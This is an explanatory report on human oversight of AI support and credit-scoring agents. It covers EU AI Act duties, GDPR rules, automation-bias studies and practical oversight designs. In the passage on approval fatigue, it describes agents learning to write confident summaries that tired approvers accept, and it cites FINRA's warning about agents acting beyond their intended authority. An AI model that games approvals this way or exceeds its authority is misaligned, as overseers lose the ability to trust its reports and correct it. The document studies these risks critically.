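Mixed roles keep employees in practice and spread angry customers among more people. Their main drawback is that employees take over chats late. Wang and colleagues suggest that better software for detecting frustration could compensate, but the operator would then depend more on it to notice customers whom busy employees miss.

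Either arrangement takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the household shop's agent handles 1,000 four-minute chats a day, or about 67 hours of conversation. If each supervisor can follow three chats at once, live supervision takes at least 22 hours of work a day. If each follows ten, it takes about 7 hours, but they will probably notice trouble much later. A small shop can't supervise every chat live, so it would have to reserve live supervision for risky topics or the first days after a change, and use automatic triggers for the rest.

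The shop could also have employees take turns supervising the AI for two hours with no other chats open, then return to ordinary customers. This would let them focus more like specialists without dealing with angry customers all day. The Taobao experiment didn't test rotation, so the shop would need to compare repeat contact and ratings before and after the change. It should also pay supervisors by the hour, because paying per chat rewards them for closing a difficult conversation quickly rather than staying to find the missing refund.

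## The EU AI Act: what the law asks of human overseers, and whether people can do it

A lender in the European Union that uses AI to score borrowers will have less freedom than Alibaba had at Taobao to decide how workers supervise the AI, because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An operator is a deployer, and is also the provider if it puts its own name on a system that it built or ordered. Providers outside the EU must also comply if the system's output is used in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

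### Why most support bots are not high-risk

Annex III of the Act gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. The entries most likely to affect customers cover AI that assesses whether a person can repay a loan, sets premiums for life and health insurance, or decides who gets public benefits. Answering delivery questions and refunding purchases are not on the list, even when mistakes are expensive.

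The line is harder to draw at a bank, where the same chat window may both explain a loan and help decide on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples.

| What the AI does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scores people who apply for a consumer loan or a mortgage | Yes |
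| Explains the terms on the application form | No |
| Tells applicants how an answer may affect their chance of approval | No, if it plays no part in the assessment |
| Handles complaints about a refused loan | No, unless it assesses the customer again |
| Looks for forged documents in applications | No, because the Act exempts fraud detection |

The system that tells applicants about their chances is the most doubtful of these. A customer who learns that her income will probably lead to a refusal may never apply, and then no overseer will see her case. The draft still treats the system as support because the formal assessment takes place elsewhere.

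A lender can't escape the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent collects a customer's income details, another scores them and a third announces the result, the three count as a single high-risk system under the draft. Nubank's credit-limit agent serves customers outside the EU, but it illustrates the difference between support, such as explaining a limit, and credit assessment, such as judging whether a customer can afford a higher one.

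Adding a person doesn't change the classification either, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow or preparatory task, such as one that only improves work a person has already finished, but not if the system profiles people.

Emotion recognition is also on the list. The Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. Taobao's program looked for frustration in written messages, so the definition probably doesn't cover it. If an operator sets its phone agent to hand over a call when it detects anger in the caller's voice, that probably does count as emotion recognition, and the operator may take on high-risk duties that it didn't have before.

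### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Suppose a lender's AI scores loan applications and a loan officer can accept or override each score. *Article 14* of the Act, as published on the European Commission's website, lists what the system's design must allow an overseer like this officer to do.

| The overseer must be able to | What the loan officer might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | A warning that scores are less reliable for people with no credit history, and an alert if refusals double overnight |
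| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Practice on cases in which the score was wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 640 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to set the score aside, and time to use it |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that leaves applications in a queue instead of half processed |

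Article 14 requires human approval of each decision only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight has to suit the risk, the context and how independently the system works.

On over-reliance, the law requires only that the officer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. She could describe this bias correctly in a training session and still accept a bad score later.

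Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the lender must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay
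- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

"Authority" is perhaps the most demanding requirement on this list. A loan officer has little authority if her manager questions every override or she must clear 60 applications an hour. Article 26 sets no limit on her caseload and leaves the lender free to organise its staff. It also treats financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial law.

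The Act's six-month retention period for logs is a minimum, and disputes can last longer. The tribunal in *Moffatt* ruled fifteen months after the passenger's chat with the Air Canada bot. An operator that deletes its records after six months may be unable to show what its system told the customer.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties for uses such as credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment came into force six days before that date, the National Law Review reports. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance.

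| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The training duty also covers ordinary support bots. Operators originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

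High-risk systems already in use when the duties start will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore introduce a scoring system in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it does not change the design significantly. This would be difficult with a system that runs on a language model, since suppliers withdraw old models after about a year. It is unclear whether moving to a new model version would count as a significant change.

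### Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 is the part of the Act most relevant to an ordinary support bot. It requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI. If the household shop subscribes to a chat tool sold under the supplier's name, the supplier must build in the notice. If the shop commissions a bot and puts it into service under its own brand, the shop is responsible for the notice.

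The duty applies to AI systems that are designed for a genuine two-way exchange and communicate directly with people. It would probably not cover a simple menu that returns fixed answers. It would probably not cover the Taobao assistant that drafts replies for a worker either, because the customer deals with the worker.

The notice must be clear, accessible and given at the start of the first interaction. The provider can leave it out only if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, and the European Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Cursor's support emails, sent under the name "Sam", would have been hard to defend under this exception.

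This duty has applied in full since 2 August 2026. Older systems have a grace period until 2 December 2026, but only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Fines for breaches of Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

### Rules on reaching a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

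A bot that refuses a $30 refund will rarely affect the customer seriously, but one that turns down a mortgage will. The exception path for the mortgage must therefore lead to someone who can change the decision, not just read out the reasons for it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores that lenders use.

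Under the AI Act, adding a loan officer doesn't lower a scoring system's risk classification. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, restricts solely automated decisions, and a decision the officer really makes isn't one. This gives a lender a reason to add an officer in a nominal role. In their guidance, European data protection authorities reject token involvement and expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. But an officer may have both and still accept nearly every score.

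Spain has gone further for everyday support. Its customer-service law of December 2025 applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as electricity. These companies may use automated systems, but customers who ask for a person must be able to speak to one. Unlike Klarna's promise that there would always be a human, this is a legal right that the company can't withdraw. Customers still depend on the company to provide someone competent.

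The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop, monitor what data agents access, record their actions and restrict what they can do. The report creates no new duties, but existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. FINRA's suggestions rely less on the person in the loop than Article 14 does, because restrictions and records work even when nobody is paying attention.

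### Why people may not manage it

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in 1983, in *Ironies of automation*, an article about factories and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to and leave people to do the rest, monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people's skills fade without practice, and they can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. The failures they have to deal with are also unusual and require more skill than the routine work did.

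Customer service fits this pattern quite well. If employees no longer handle simple refunds, experienced staff may forget the details of the procedure, and new staff never learn it on easy cases. Both will find it harder to notice when the AI agent has skipped a step.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, tool calls and explanations, which appear faster than anyone can check them, and judge each step as an expert would. When the agent repeatedly asks for approval, she stops reading what she approves, a problem known as approval fatigue.

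Her approvals can then make the agent worse. If a company trains the agent on them as signs of success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. T-Tech's researchers had a related problem with staff who rejected an AI's suggestions out of personal preference. A tired person's approvals could mislead even more because they contain no sign of disagreement.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Its most direct evidence comes from programming, where experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding is of very little use for predicting whether an employee will notice a wrong refund.

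Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias more directly in an experiment with 27 radiologists, published in *Radiology* in 2023. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each image on the standard scale for breast cancer risk. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

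| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is a problem for Article 26, which relies on overseers' competence and training. The size of the gap is harder to apply to other work. Part of it may come from correct suggestions improving the radiologists' accuracy, and reading a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a refund with a receipt. An AI that is wrong 12 times in 40 is also much worse than most operators would accept. An overseer of a more accurate system would see fewer errors but, by Bainbridge's argument, would also be less prepared for them.

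### Who gets the blame

When an overseer misses an error, her name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

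One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, although the automation had helped put them in that position.

Taobao's workers were in a milder version of this position, because customers gave one rating for the AI's work and theirs together.

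The AI Act places the deployer's duties on the company, and the European Commission explains that employees who act under the company's instructions and control aren't deployers themselves. But a manager can still blame a loan officer who oversees the system. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely an overseer followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. A lender could defend itself by showing that its system came with a warning and that the loan officer ignored it.

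Before an operator blames an employee for a missed error, it should ask whether she could see the evidence, had time to read it and could have refused without being penalised. If any answer is no, the operator should record the error as a workflow failure and keep it out of her personnel file.

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) makes a broader objection. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, by making faulty systems seem safe and by shifting responsibility away from the agencies that chose those systems. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before they start using it.

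Article 14 only partly meets this objection. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it sets no measure of success, such as the share of errors an overseer should catch. Green wrote about governments, but a business can apply his test by checking which errors its approvers catch before relying on them.

### Pauses, rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people are needed and propose ways to help them, some for developers and others for the companies that use the agents. The household shop could easily try several of these.

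A deliberate pause makes the employee think before she sees the AI's answer. The screen could show her the order and the complaint and prompt her to enter a refund amount before it reveals that the agent proposes $180. If she has entered $40, she has a reason to look again. The software could also include a box for her to say what evidence would change her mind, though people will soon type anything into it if it appears 50 times a day.

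A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gives some support for such pauses. In it, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's explanation did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If an operator lets its staff choose the interface they like best, they may therefore choose the one that reduces over-reliance least.

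Rotation and breaks limit how long anyone has to watch the AI. Regular practice without the AI maintains the skills Bainbridge worried about. The shop's employees could handle all delivery questions themselves for two hours a week, which would also show the owner how long the work takes if the agent has to be switched off. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers not benefit from the approvals they give, and that employers drop targets that reward fast approval.

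Planted errors test whether an overseer is still paying attention. The quality lead slips known mistakes into the queue, such as a refund for an unpaid order, and counts how many the approver stops. Software must keep these cases from reaching a customer or the ledger. If the approver catches 14 of 20, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. The same method can improve the weekly review. A reviewer who catches 70% of planted failures and finds 21 real ones has probably missed about 9 others, if the real failures are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

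Planted errors also help to interpret approval times. If an employee took 40 seconds to approve a refund in March and takes 6 in June, she may have become more skilled or stopped reading. The share of planted errors she catches can show which.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff will adapt to whatever the company measures. An approver who knows that short approval times look bad can leave the window open while doing something else. There is also a legal risk in the EU, because Annex III covers AI used to manage workers. If the shop used AI to evaluate individual reviewers from these data, that system might be high-risk even though its support bot is not.

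The remedies draw mainly on medicine, programming and psychology, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of them in customer service. The Taobao experiment can't show whether regular practice helps, because every worker who had the AI also still served ordinary customers.

### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that overseers will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This difference makes oversight harder, but we can't infer from it how much worse people get at the task. Finding out would require following support staff for about a year and measuring how many errors they catch.

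Better tools might also help. Mitchell and colleagues propose some, such as showing related actions together for a single review. But they point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust the system too much. An employee in the seventh hour of her shift may also not read the explanation, and shortening the shift would address that.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute a third view, that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's ratings can't produce it if the raters prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Even a perfectly obedient agent could refund the same lamp twice if it couldn't see the first refund.

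### From approvals to limits and review

If attention is scarce, an operator should direct it to where it prevents the most harm. Suppose the household shop's agent issues 500 refunds a day, averaging $20 each, and 1 in 100 is wrong. An employee who checks each for one minute needs 8 hours and 20 minutes. She will probably miss some of the five wrong refunds by the afternoon, but even if she catches them all, she saves the shop $100, while her time costs $250 at $30 an hour.

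The shop could instead rely on its $50 cap for these refunds and ask her to approve only the larger ones. If there are 10 a day and she spends ten minutes on each, she has 400 minutes left, enough to read 80 random conversations at five minutes each. If she recognises every failure, her chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of chats is 55% on the first day and 98% within five days. Correcting the cause stops the fault for every customer, whereas rejecting a refund stops only one mistake.

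This part of the argument has better support from customer service, though most of the evidence comes from simulations. In *Concordat*, unconfirmed changes stopped when software enforced the confirmation rule. Nubank and T-Bank have used conversation review in live service, but neither bank compared it with approving each action, so its advantage over approval is only inferred.

Human approval beforehand still makes sense for actions that are rare, expensive and hard to undo, since a review the following week comes too late. A lender also can't replace its loan officers with a weekly sample review if the law entitles a refused applicant to human intervention. For high-risk systems, Article 14 allows some oversight measures to be built into the system, but people must still be able to oversee it effectively. The lender could let software reject applications with missing documents, keep the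 caseload small enough for officers to consider each application properly, and plant a few wrong scores each month to see whether the officers notice.
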